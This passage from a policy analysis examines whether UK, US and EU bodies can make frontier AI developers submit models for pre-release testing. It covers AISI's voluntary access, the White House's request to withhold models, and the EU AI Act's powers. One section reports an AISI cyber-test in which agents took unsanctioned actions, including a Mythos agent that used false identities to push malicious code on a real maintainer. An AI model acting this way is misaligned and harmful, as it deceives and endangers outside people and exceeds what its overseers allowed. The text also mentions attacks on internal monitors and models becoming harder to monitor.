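By 2026 ministers were describing almost complete coverage. On 20 May the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told the House of Commons that AISI was one of the only labs in the world to have "engaged with all the frontier companies" before they deployed their models, and he mentioned Anthropic's Mythos, according to a transcript on the website Westminster Brief. "Engaged with" could mean less than a full test, and Narayan was more precise in evidence to Parliament on 8 July. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reported him saying that AISI received early access to recent core frontier models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. The same three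 companies made the original pledge in 2023. Microsoft had signed an agreement with AISI in May, but Meta and xAI weren't on Narayan's list.

The quality of access improved more clearly than its breadth. By summer 2026, AISI was testing the hacking abilities of leading models with some of their safeguards switched off (step 2 on the access scale). In July it also published early lessons from attacking companies' internal monitors, which are meant to catch a model misbehaving while the developer's own staff use it. The public has no access to these monitors.

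How long testers got is less clear, because neither ministers nor the institute announced a minimum period.

### A new name and the same powers

The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. It said the institute would focus on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and no longer on bias or freedom of speech. The institute also gained a team to study criminal misuse jointly with the Home Office.

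The institute's testing changed less than its new name suggests. By April 2024 it had tested models in four areas: cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025), published ten months after the renaming, lists the same areas and adds human influence.

The renaming also didn't change what AISI could demand. The institute is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and no act of Parliament gives it powers of its own. A minister can rename it or reassign its staff, but neither change would let it force a company to hand over a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI relies on the goodwill of frontier developers and that only legislation would change this.

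The new focus may have made developers slightly more willing to consent to testing. They had more to gain from British help with weapons and hacking risks, where the government knows things they don't, than from British views on bias. The Trump administration also preferred national security work, and renamed its own institute four months after Britain did. But AISI already had early access to leading models before February 2025, so the new name probably made little difference.

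### What ministers said about legal powers

In opposition, Labour had promised to make independent testing of new models compulsory. In July 2025, a year after the party took office, a member of Parliament asked whether the technology secretary planned to give AISI statutory powers. Feryal Clark, a junior minister, replied without mentioning the institute. Her answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), was that the government believed "most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use" by existing expert regulators.

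Regulation at the point of use makes sense for a bank that uses AI to judge loan applications, because the financial regulator already supervises the bank. It helps much less with an unreleased model on a developer's own servers, because nobody outside the company is using the model yet and sector regulators have no customer or product to inspect.

Narayan gave a fuller answer in May 2026, when an MP asked him about moving beyond non-binding agreements. He cited rules on the use of AI and new powers to bring unregulated chatbots under the law on illegal content, and said there were "some voluntary requirements on top of that". Though nearly contradictory, the phrase describes the arrangement fairly well, since officials expected the tests to happen but couldn't insist on them.

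Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, then pointed out that AISI's pre-release work hadn't stopped xAI's Grok from producing more than three million sexualized images. She asked whether it was time to review the voluntary approach. Narayan replied that a number of the images were already illegal, and that conversations about further policy were continuing. His reply addressed punishing harm after release rather than the pre-release checks Dodds had asked about. Still, compulsory testing would have prevented the images only if the tests had covered that kind of misuse and someone had had the power to delay the release.

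By 8 July, Narayan was willing to say in evidence that legislation could eventually form part of the government's approach. One of AISI's own tests later went wrong.

Between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of AISI's 122 hacking test runs, and some of these actions reached real people and systems. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, a Mythos agent created false online identities and tried to persuade the maintainer of a real open-source project to approve malicious code. The attempt failed, and AISI identified no harm. AISI staff had deliberately given the agents internet access and disabled some safeguards, and the agents had no explicit instructions about what not to do online, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*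 (2026) notes that internet access is no longer standard in these tests.

The incident could be used to argue both for and against compelling developers to cooperate. AISI found the behavior because two companies had let it run their models without the usual protections, which it had no right to do without their consent. But a developer could reasonably hesitate to lend such a model to an outside tester whose setup had let a model reach strangers.

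On 4 August, the day AISI published its report, IT Pro's *Reports* carried remarks that Narayan had made to Reuters about rules to force testing before deployment. He said that if regulation came to seem useful for keeping the public safe, "of course, we will look at it". He also called Britain's early access "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had the same. This was the furthest he had gone toward a law, but he gave no date for one and no condition that would trigger it. IT Pro also quoted the data protection regulator, which does have compulsory powers over personal data, as saying only that it was monitoring the recent hacking incidents closely.

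The government kept that position into the autumn. In September it declined to support a bill from the Labour MP Alex Sobel to ban the development of superintelligent AI in Britain, though it was "exploring" narrower measures on national security (Figueiredo 2026, *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*).

### The White House request

At the start of September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, called this the first time the company had bypassed the institute. But Politico had reported that Anthropic also released its March 2024 models without giving them to AISI, so this was the first time since the company began cooperating. Anthropic said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organizations, and that it was working with the US government to extend access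 to partners in the US and abroad.

British officials thus faced the refusal test in practice, and AISI was left with slightly less access than the lowest step on the access scale. Step 0 assumes that testers can at least use the public product, but Mythos 5.1 had no public release, so AISI couldn't even buy a subscription. The government announced no penalty, and the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

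OpenAI acted differently, and AISI tested the company's Astra model in the same week. OpenAI released the model on 3 September and classed it as having a "critical" level of hacking ability.

Politico reported on 24 September that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). Anthropic appeared to have complied so far, and AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to the company's model.

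American officials explained that they wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). This is plausible, since a model that is very good at finding software flaws could find them in American government networks, and officials might want to fix those flaws before anyone else, even an ally, looked for them. But a senior official also told Politico that the US should go first "because they're American companies", and said this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That reasoning would apply just as well to a model with no unusual hacking ability.

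The companies had released three more models two days before Politico's report. Trump met the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, at the United Nations in New York on the same day as the releases. The table lists what AISI is known to have received that month.

| Model | Developer | Release | Did AISI get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Early September, to selected US organizations | Not before release |
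| Astra | OpenAI | 3 September | Yes, in the week of release |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 22 September | Reportedly not before release, but unconfirmed |
| GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 22 September | Unclear |

The entry for Opus 5.5 is based on *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), which counted the model as the second Anthropic had declined to submit in a month. Neither company had answered Kelly's questions when the article was published.

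On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision. American developers could again give AISI early access without getting into trouble with their own government, according to a Reuters summary in The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Trump's representatives and the two companies didn't immediately comment. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, adds that the reversal followed private lobbying by Narayan and also restored access to unreleased Google DeepMind models, although earlier reports of the request had named only OpenAI and Anthropic.

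Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI regained access after 17 days. That is the time between the two newspaper reports, and the interruption may have been longer. AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since early September, more than five weeks before the *Telegraph* story. It isn't clear whether Anthropic then gave AISI that model, or which unreleased model AISI tested next.

### Two consents instead of one

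This evidence falls short of showing that Washington controlled British testing. OpenAI and Anthropic had the same home government, yet in the same week AISI got OpenAI's Astra and not Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Perhaps US testers had already finished with Astra, or the White House made its request, whose date is unknown, after OpenAI had shared the model. The two companies may also have judged the risk differently. After the June shutdown, and with its Pentagon case still in court, Anthropic had more reason than OpenAI to avoid another quarrel.

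Butcher describes the September measure as an order, but Politico and Reuters reported a request, and none of these accounts cites a law behind it. A developer could have shared its model with AISI anyway, but it would have known that the Commerce Department could require a license, as it had in June, before any foreign person used the model, including most of AISI's staff. That possibility gave the White House's request considerable weight.

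So British access needed the developer's agreement and, at least for the most capable American models, the US government's tolerance. Either could end it. Britain had little say over the US government's position because it was not a party to whatever the White House and the companies agreed. The Mythos 5.1 decision had already raised fears in Britain that frontier reviews would become the "sole province of Washington", as Ruberry (2026) put it in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

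Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If Butcher's summary is right that DeepMind also needed the US government's permission, then being based in Britain gave the UK government no special claim on DeepMind's models.

### What AISI had to offer

Britain had more to rely on than developers' goodwill. AISI's early tests had found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and a developer would much rather hear about those before a launch than after. The institute had a budget of about £80 million a year and a much larger staff than CAISI's. Other evaluators, including some in the United States, use its free testing software, Inspect. AISI is also connected to British intelligence and cybersecurity agencies, and through them to classified knowledge about weapons and hacking.

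Some of this was also useful to the US government. In July, AISI and CAISI jointly assessed the hacking abilities of the Chinese model Kimi K3 and reported that it trailed the leading closed American models. CAISI, a small office, had good reason to want a larger partner for such work.

These advantages are real, but developers can find substitutes. An American developer can get classified expertise from its own government, whose NSA was taking over much of the hacking review that summer. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also see growing competition from other public bodies and American nonprofits. Unlike these alternatives, AISI could offer a well-funded second opinion from a government other than Washington's. Developers may value that when they want to reassure foreign customers, but the White House had no obvious reason to value it in September. No one publicly explained the October reversal,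 so it is impossible to say whether AISI's usefulness or ordinary diplomacy persuaded the Americans.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri recommend that AISI rely less on privileged access. They want it to help build a British industry of private AI testers and do more research on verification and on tracing what AI agents do. AISI could continue this work if developers stopped providing models, but the government wouldn't learn from it what those models could do.

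On the exit measure, AISI moved from 0 in 2023 to about step 1. A developer that withdrew would lose free specialist testing, but Britain would lose its only way to examine unreleased models. Access was often at step 2 when a developer cooperated. Information stayed at step 1 because companies still chose what to tell testers. Access and information both fell to 0 if a company refused, and sanctions stayed at 0 throughout.

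### Why Britain still had no law

Narayan sounded tougher after the September episode. On 12 October he was due to warn in a London speech that developers couldn't be left to regulate themselves, and to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would require companies running critical infrastructure to report more AI-related security breaches. The changes were aimed at users of AI, such as power and water companies, and gave AISI no right of access to developers' models. The institute published its own plans for technical standards the same day, and wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers".

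The strongest call for a firmer arrangement came from Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, Britain's foreign intelligence service. On 5 December she told the Doha Forum that developers should open their models, including open-weight ones, to independent testing before release. "Released models cannot be recalled," she said, as Constantin (2026) reported in *MI6 chief asks AI labs for pre-release testing and China hotlines*. She compared the idea to safety checks on aircraft and medicines. Regulators can keep those products off the market, however, while Metreweli was asking companies to agree to testing.

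The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, went on television and rejected a compulsory testing law. Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026) reports his argument that a law passed by Britain alone would do little to restrain frontier development, which the United States and China dominate, and might deprive the country of access to technology it needed, including for defense. The government preferred to seek common international safeguards through its G20 presidency in 2027. Burnham had kept open the option of acting before those talks finished.

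Reynolds expected that if Britain demanded too much, developers would leave it out and Britain would suffer more than they did. That is a serious objection to a law that delayed launches or limited what developers could build. It is a weaker objection to a duty to lend AISI a copy of a model for testing, which the three leading developers were already doing voluntarily and which wouldn't by itself delay a sale. Such a duty could still conflict with instructions from Washington not to share the model. In September, it might have forced Anthropic to choose between breaking British law, defying the White House and keeping its next model out of Britain.

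## Is the EU code of practice voluntary?

While British ministers were arguing against a testing law, the European Union already had a law on frontier models, the AI Act. The act places duties on the developers of the most capable models, and a code of practice published in July 2025 gives them one way to show they are meeting those duties. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that want to put these models on the EU market must meet the duties whether or not they sign.

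### Which models the law covers

The Act's strictest rules for AI models apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can competently do a wide range of tasks. A risk is systemic if it comes specifically from "high-impact capabilities", or abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and has a significant impact on the EU market that can spread widely. That impact must arise either because the model reaches so many people or because it could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

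The Act uses computing power as a proxy for these abilities. It presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, according to the European Commission's online text of *Article 51*. That is a tenth of the general threshold in Biden's 2023 order. A developer above the threshold can try to show that its model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

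Article 55 of the Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives developers of these models four main duties. They must test their models, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks, and report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them until August 2026. For models that were already on the market when the duties took effect, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

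### A voluntary way to meet a legal duty

Article 55 doesn't specify how much testing is enough or how many days "undue delay" means. The code supplies much of that detail. Thirteen independent experts appointed by the AI Office led the drafting, and more than 1,400 people took part, including participants from industry, universities and civil society. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and only the last is specific to models with systemic risk.

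The European Commission says the code "does not impose obligations" and only helps companies meet those they already have. A company that does not sign must show the Commission that it complies by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to explain its measures, for instance with a gap analysis comparing them to the code's. A developer that refuses to sign may therefore still have to measure itself against the code.

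Even a signatory that follows the code has not conclusively proved that it complies with the Act. Signatories can withdraw at any time, but they would then have to prove their compliance another way.

### What the AI Office learns

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) starts with a framework in which a developer explains how it will decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. The developer has to consider at least four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. For each danger, it sets measurable risk levels and describes the protections it would need at each level. It also estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest level its models have reached.

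A company must give its framework final approval at least two weeks before releasing the model. The AI Office gets the full framework within five business days of that approval, so officials should have it by about a week before launch. They learn what limits the company has chosen, but no outside evaluator has to approve those limits.

In the second document, the model report, the developer justifies its decision to go ahead with a particular model and gives all the test results relevant to understanding its risks, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Officials also learn how the developer trained the model, what access its testers had, and roughly how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. This is far more than the UK institute could insist on, and it would help officials judge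 whether a low test score comes from a weak test.

But a developer doesn't have to give the AI Office the report until it releases the model, and if it acts in good faith and promptly provides an interim version, it can send most of the report up to 15 business days later. Officials could receive the full test results three weeks after the public gets the model. The developer can't redact the report unless national security law requires it to. That exception could matter for American models, since the US government's benchmark for hacking ability is classified.

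The developer must also bring in independent outside evaluators of its choice before release. It must explain its choice to the AI Office and pass on any reports the evaluators have written, as far as confidentiality allows. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's internal calculations and a version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues give 20 business days as an example of enough time for most tests.

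A developer doesn't need outside evaluators in two cases. The first is when its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. The new model must raise no materially different dangers and score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially increase the risk. A model that advances the frontier should rarely qualify. The second is when the developer searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but can't appoint anyone qualified. It can then release the model, but must account for the extra uncertainty when it assesses the risk.

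After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exception applies. The developer again chooses the evaluators, using criteria it must publish. It can't retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

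The firmest deadlines are for reporting serious incidents. The reporting period begins when the developer learns that its model was involved, and the developer must report the incident even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm.

| What the model led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
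| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

The developer first reports to the AI Office what happened, who was harmed, which model was involved and what the developer has done about it. It must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report analysing the causes within 60 days of resolving it. Outside evaluators take part only if the developer wants them, so officials depend on the developer's own investigation.

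### Who signed and who refused

Kroet (2025) reported that the Commission counted 26 companies among the first signatories on 1 August 2025. By September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories. It isn't clear why the number was lower. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were still on the list, but it did not include DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models the American and British institutes have examined.

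Meta announced on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code, according to Khayat, of the law firm UGGC Avocats. Its global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, said that the code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act. The code does go beyond the text of Article 55, which doesn't mention outside evaluators or a five-day deadline. But Meta was still bound by the Act without signing the code.

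Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has made the same safety commitments as OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the code harmful to innovation, and the copyright rules an overreach. Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that neither company had changed its position a year later.

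Signing mainly brings an easier relationship with the regulator. The Commission focuses on whether signatories follow the code, and in the first year it treated those that hadn't fully implemented it as acting in good faith. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information and access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories also expected smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

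Companies are not forced to sign the code. Meta refused, and the Commission could not punish it for that alone. The Commission did, however, make refusal less attractive. Christoph (2026) argues in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* that visibly heavier scrutiny of companies like Meta would give others a tangible reason to sign. The Commission can demand information, evaluate models and impose fines whether or not a company has signed.

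### Self-description or usable law?

A skeptic could say that the industry negotiated terms it was willing to accept and the Commission then approved them. Developers had their own workshops with the drafters, and some of the terms became easier for them. The Decoder reported that the first draft named the AI Office as a possible tester before release. In the final version, the developer appoints the evaluators. It could still pick a government institute, but no measure in the chapter entitles the AI Office to run the model. The change removed a possible tester that developers couldn't choose, but that doesn't prove they lobbied for it.

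The code also calls for more testing time than at least one signatory was giving its testers. Charnock and colleagues reported that the UK institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released about two months after signing the code. The code's figure is 20 business days. Anthropic didn't necessarily breach the code, because that figure is only an example and the company may have relied on other evaluators too, but a company describing its own practice would be unlikely to choose 20 days.

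Others see the code mainly as a practical guide to the law. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, called the safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. The Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models* describes a form, issued in November 2025, with fields for the incident details listed in the code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) applies methods of legal interpretation to the code's rules on who manages risk inside a company, and produces a detailed checklist. The need for such a report suggests that parts of the code were still too vague to follow easily.

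The practical reading fits the reporting rules best, because an official can check whether a report arrived within five days and included the test samples. The skeptical reading is more convincing on the decision to release a model, because the developer sets the acceptable level of risk, measures its own model against it and chooses the outsiders who check the work. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 several civil society groups, joined by researchers including Stuart Russell, complained in an open letter that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations. They asked the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims.

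### How signatories performed in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI published its own account of how its safety work follows the code (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*). The Hugging Face attack and Anthropic's three incidents that summer are a better test of whether developers follow the code.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers, describes the supervision before August as very cooperative. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) reports that a Commission spokesman said on 11 September it was "high time" that developers got their advanced models under control. The AI Office had found the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered about the incidents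 insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report.

In November the Commission was still asking both companies how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. Signatories had promised to provide much of this information unprompted. Incident reports should cover the harm and the response, and Samwald and colleagues specifically say that a model report should explain less readable reasoning. The Commission's questions suggest that what the companies had sent was not enough for it to understand what had happened. They don't prove that either company broke the code, since officials may have wanted more detail than the reports had to contain.

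OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the EU as a serious incident. Hennis (2026) points out in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the Act may not have required this. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. They may fall outside it because its definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But Article 55 requires developers to deal with risks that arise from a model's development, not just from its sale.

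Signatories can less easily make that argument, because they promised to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including before release. If the narrower reading of the Act is right, the code is genuinely voluntary for unreleased models, and a developer that had never signed could have left a similar attack unreported.

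## Can the EU AI Office examine a model the developer wants to withhold?

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a frontier model on the EU market, including its weights, and to fine a developer that refuses. Its AI Office does this work with legal backing that the American and British institutes lack. By early December, though, the Commission had not announced using this power to access any model. The power is also much weaker over models that a developer hasn't released or doesn't offer in Europe.

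### The powers, article by article

The mildest power, set out in the European Commission's online text of *Article 91*, lets officials request the records a developer must keep under the AI Act and any other information they need to check whether it is complying. The request must include a legal basis, a purpose, a deadline and a warning about the fines for false, incomplete or misleading answers. A developer's lawyers can reply on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

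The European Commission's *Article 92* allows the AI Office to test a model after consulting the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Office can do this to check a developer's compliance if the information it got under Article 91 was insufficient. It can also test a model to investigate a systemic risk, without having to ask for documents first. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

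Article 92 mentions access through software interfaces and "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the weights, access to the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while they are using it. They can ask for every level of access the developer gives its own employees. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would record their activity, which stops it from learning the test questions. The regulation took effect on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

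This is step 3 on the access scale. The public record doesn't show CAISI or AISI reaching it even when developers cooperated.

Under the European Commission's *Article 93*, the Commission can ask a developer to make changes, including measures to reduce a risk, or to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can request risk reduction only after an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer that blocks the evaluation also blocks that request. Restriction, withdrawal and recall are harsher, but the Commission can request them without an evaluation if they are "necessary and appropriate". A developer can also offer commitments during talks with the AI Office, and the Commission can then make them binding.

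The European Commission can back up its other powers with fines. Its *Article 101* sets the maximum at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer risks a fine if it intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, ignores a request for information, answers misleadingly, refuses access for an evaluation or fails to carry out a measure under Article 93. In The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, Elisabetta Righini of the law firm Sidley Austin says that refusing a request or blocking an evaluation is "finable on its own", so the Commission wouldn't have to prove that the model was dangerous.

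A developer with a worldwide turnover of €20 billion could be fined for refusing an evaluation by up to 3% of that turnover, or €600 million, which is about 11 days of its sales. For a start-up with a turnover of €300 million, 3% would be €9 million, so the maximum is €15 million instead. Christoph gives a lower maximum for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, which would cut the larger developer's maximum fine to €200 million. The current text of Article 101 has no such lower tier.

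It is less clear what a developer would pay if it kept refusing. Article 101 and the implementing regulation both mention "periodic penalty payments", which normally add up for as long as a company refuses to comply. But Article 101 sets no rate for them, and the paragraph that empowers the Commission to punish developers mentions only fines.

### From the first letter to the courts

The table shows how the dispute could proceed if the developer sells a model in the EU but refuses to let officials run the version without safeguards.

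| Step | Time allowed | The developer's options |
|---|---|---|
| Informal letter or dialogue | No set limit | Decline, and wait for a formal request |
| Formal request for information | The Commission sets a deadline and can extend it | Answer, or risk a fine |
| Decision demanding access | The Commission sets a deadline and can extend it | Open the model, or risk a fine |
| Preliminary findings | At least 21 days to reply | Argue its case in up to 50 pages |
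| Decision on a fine | Five years from the offense; each new investigative step restarts the period, up to ten years in all | Pay, or go to court |
| Review by the EU's Court of Justice | No limit in the Act | Ask the judges to cancel or reduce the fine, though they can also increase it |

On paper, the Commission could go from demanding access to imposing a fine within a few months. Its record under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on large online platforms, suggests it would take longer. Christoph notes that the law's main duties for the largest platforms took effect in August 2023 and that the Commission opened a case against X within months, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. An appeal could add years. By then, a company that releases new models every few months would have replaced the disputed one several times.

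The implementing regulation lets the Commission act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens a case, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission must find an apparent breach of the Act and an urgent risk of serious damage. This power is the closest EU equivalent to the letter that shut down Anthropic's models in June. It would be hard to use against a developer that had simply refused access, because officials would need evidence of an urgent danger in a model they hadn't been able to examine. A developer might also challenge the power itself, because the Commission created it in a regulation on procedures and the Act's own articles on evaluations, measures and fines don't mention interim orders.

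### Models the AI Office may not reach

The Act can apply to American companies. According to The Next Web, the AI Office's powers cover any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, and non-EU companies must appoint a representative there. The powers depend on whether the developer puts the model on the EU market, which leaves gaps.

The biggest gap is before release, because the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models still in research or development. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think this puts models in testing beyond the Act's reach. The Commission could cite Article 55 in response, but a developer that refused an evaluation before launch would have a reasonable argument in court. So would a developer that kept a model only for its own research, and that model could be its most capable.

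According to *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, a question-and-answer page from the European Commission, developers must notify the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models. A developer that plans to sell such a model in Europe therefore can't easily hide that it is coming, but knowing that a model exists doesn't mean officials can test it.

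Open-weight models pose a different problem because anyone can copy them. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, points to attempts at enforcement against the Chinese developer DeepSeek. A legal representative in Europe had little influence over a file that anyone could download and share. The Commission could fine the developer but couldn't recall every copy.

The transition period for models released before August 2025 leaves a smaller gap. Many businesses still use those models, but the leading models of late 2026 are all newer.

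The scores therefore depend heavily on whether the model is on sale in the EU. If it is, the law puts access, information and sanctions at step 3. For an unreleased model, access could fall to step 0 if the courts accept the narrow reading of the Act. Information would be at about step 2 because of the duty to notify.

### A small office that prefers to talk

Soares reported that the AI Office had 145 staff in July, including 38 working on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission proposed adding 38 people for enforcement, subject to the EU's 2027 budget. The office is larger than CAISI, but it also has to enforce rules on copyright, transparency and some AI systems. Christoph cites a report by Pour Demain, a think tank, that recommended having at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models.

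The office can borrow expertise from the Scientific Panel's 60 members, and it has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise it on matters including model testing, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The office also opened a channel for whistleblowers at AI companies. The channel could matter because a tip from an employee is one of the few ways officials could learn that a developer had left something out of its answers.

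Outside experts can only partly solve the staffing problem. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider whether that person has had a contract with any AI developer in the previous 12 months. The rule protects the evaluation's independence, but it shrinks an already small pool of candidates because many people who know how to test frontier models have worked with the companies that make them.

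Even with more staff, the office would probably start by talking to the developer. According to the Commission's question-and-answer page, "technical compliance dialogues" are "a first tool of choice" and would continue, perhaps more intensively, from August. The office would use its formal powers if the dialogues weren't enough.

Starting with a dialogue makes sense because engineers may explain more in a meeting than lawyers would put in a formal reply, and because it takes less staff time than a case that could end up in court. But the law sets no deadline for this first stage, so a developer can decide how long it lasts.

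### What the AI Office had done by December

The Commission sent its first formal requests to more than 30 developers in late August, according to Cornelißen. Some questions were about safety and security, and others were about copyright and transparency. Mätzler adds that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

Most of the companies that received requests weren't already in informal talks with the AI Office. According to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests didn't cover every developer because the Commission had been in close dialogue with some of them. This is a sensible way to reach companies that have kept quiet, but it also meant that a developer could put off a formal request by talking with the Commission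 informally.

The AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic in the autumn after judging that the documents they had volunteered about their summer hacking incidents were insufficient, Constantin reported in October, citing Euronews. Virkkunen told an audience in Dublin on 14 October that the requests dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models, but she did not name the companies. On 9 October, the Scientific Panel had held a special meeting about incidents in which developers lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*.

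Euronews called this an investigation, which it was in the ordinary sense, but the implementing regulation treats opening proceedings toward a fine as a separate, later step. By early December, the Commission had announced no such proceedings against any AI developer, and no evaluation under Article 92, order under Article 93 or fine. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* explains that the formal case the Commission opened in January 2026 over sexualized images made with Grok was against X under the Digital Services Act.

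In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously mentioned a recall publicly in connection with specific incidents.

### Five months to get Mythos

Anthropic's Mythos is the best available test of what Europe could get from a reluctant developer. Anthropic announced the model in April 2026 and gave it only to selected partners. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the AI Office's director, Lucilla Sioli, told a European Parliament hearing on 6 May that talks with Anthropic had not secured access. Anthropic had declined to attend the hearing, citing short notice. The Commission's spokesman promised that once the powers took effect in August, "we will ensure to receive, if needed, (Mythos) access".

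OpenAI took advantage of the dispute by writing to the Commission that same month to offer access to its new model with hacking abilities. It said it was contacting member states too. So a developer could see a commercial or political benefit in cooperating while its rival held back.

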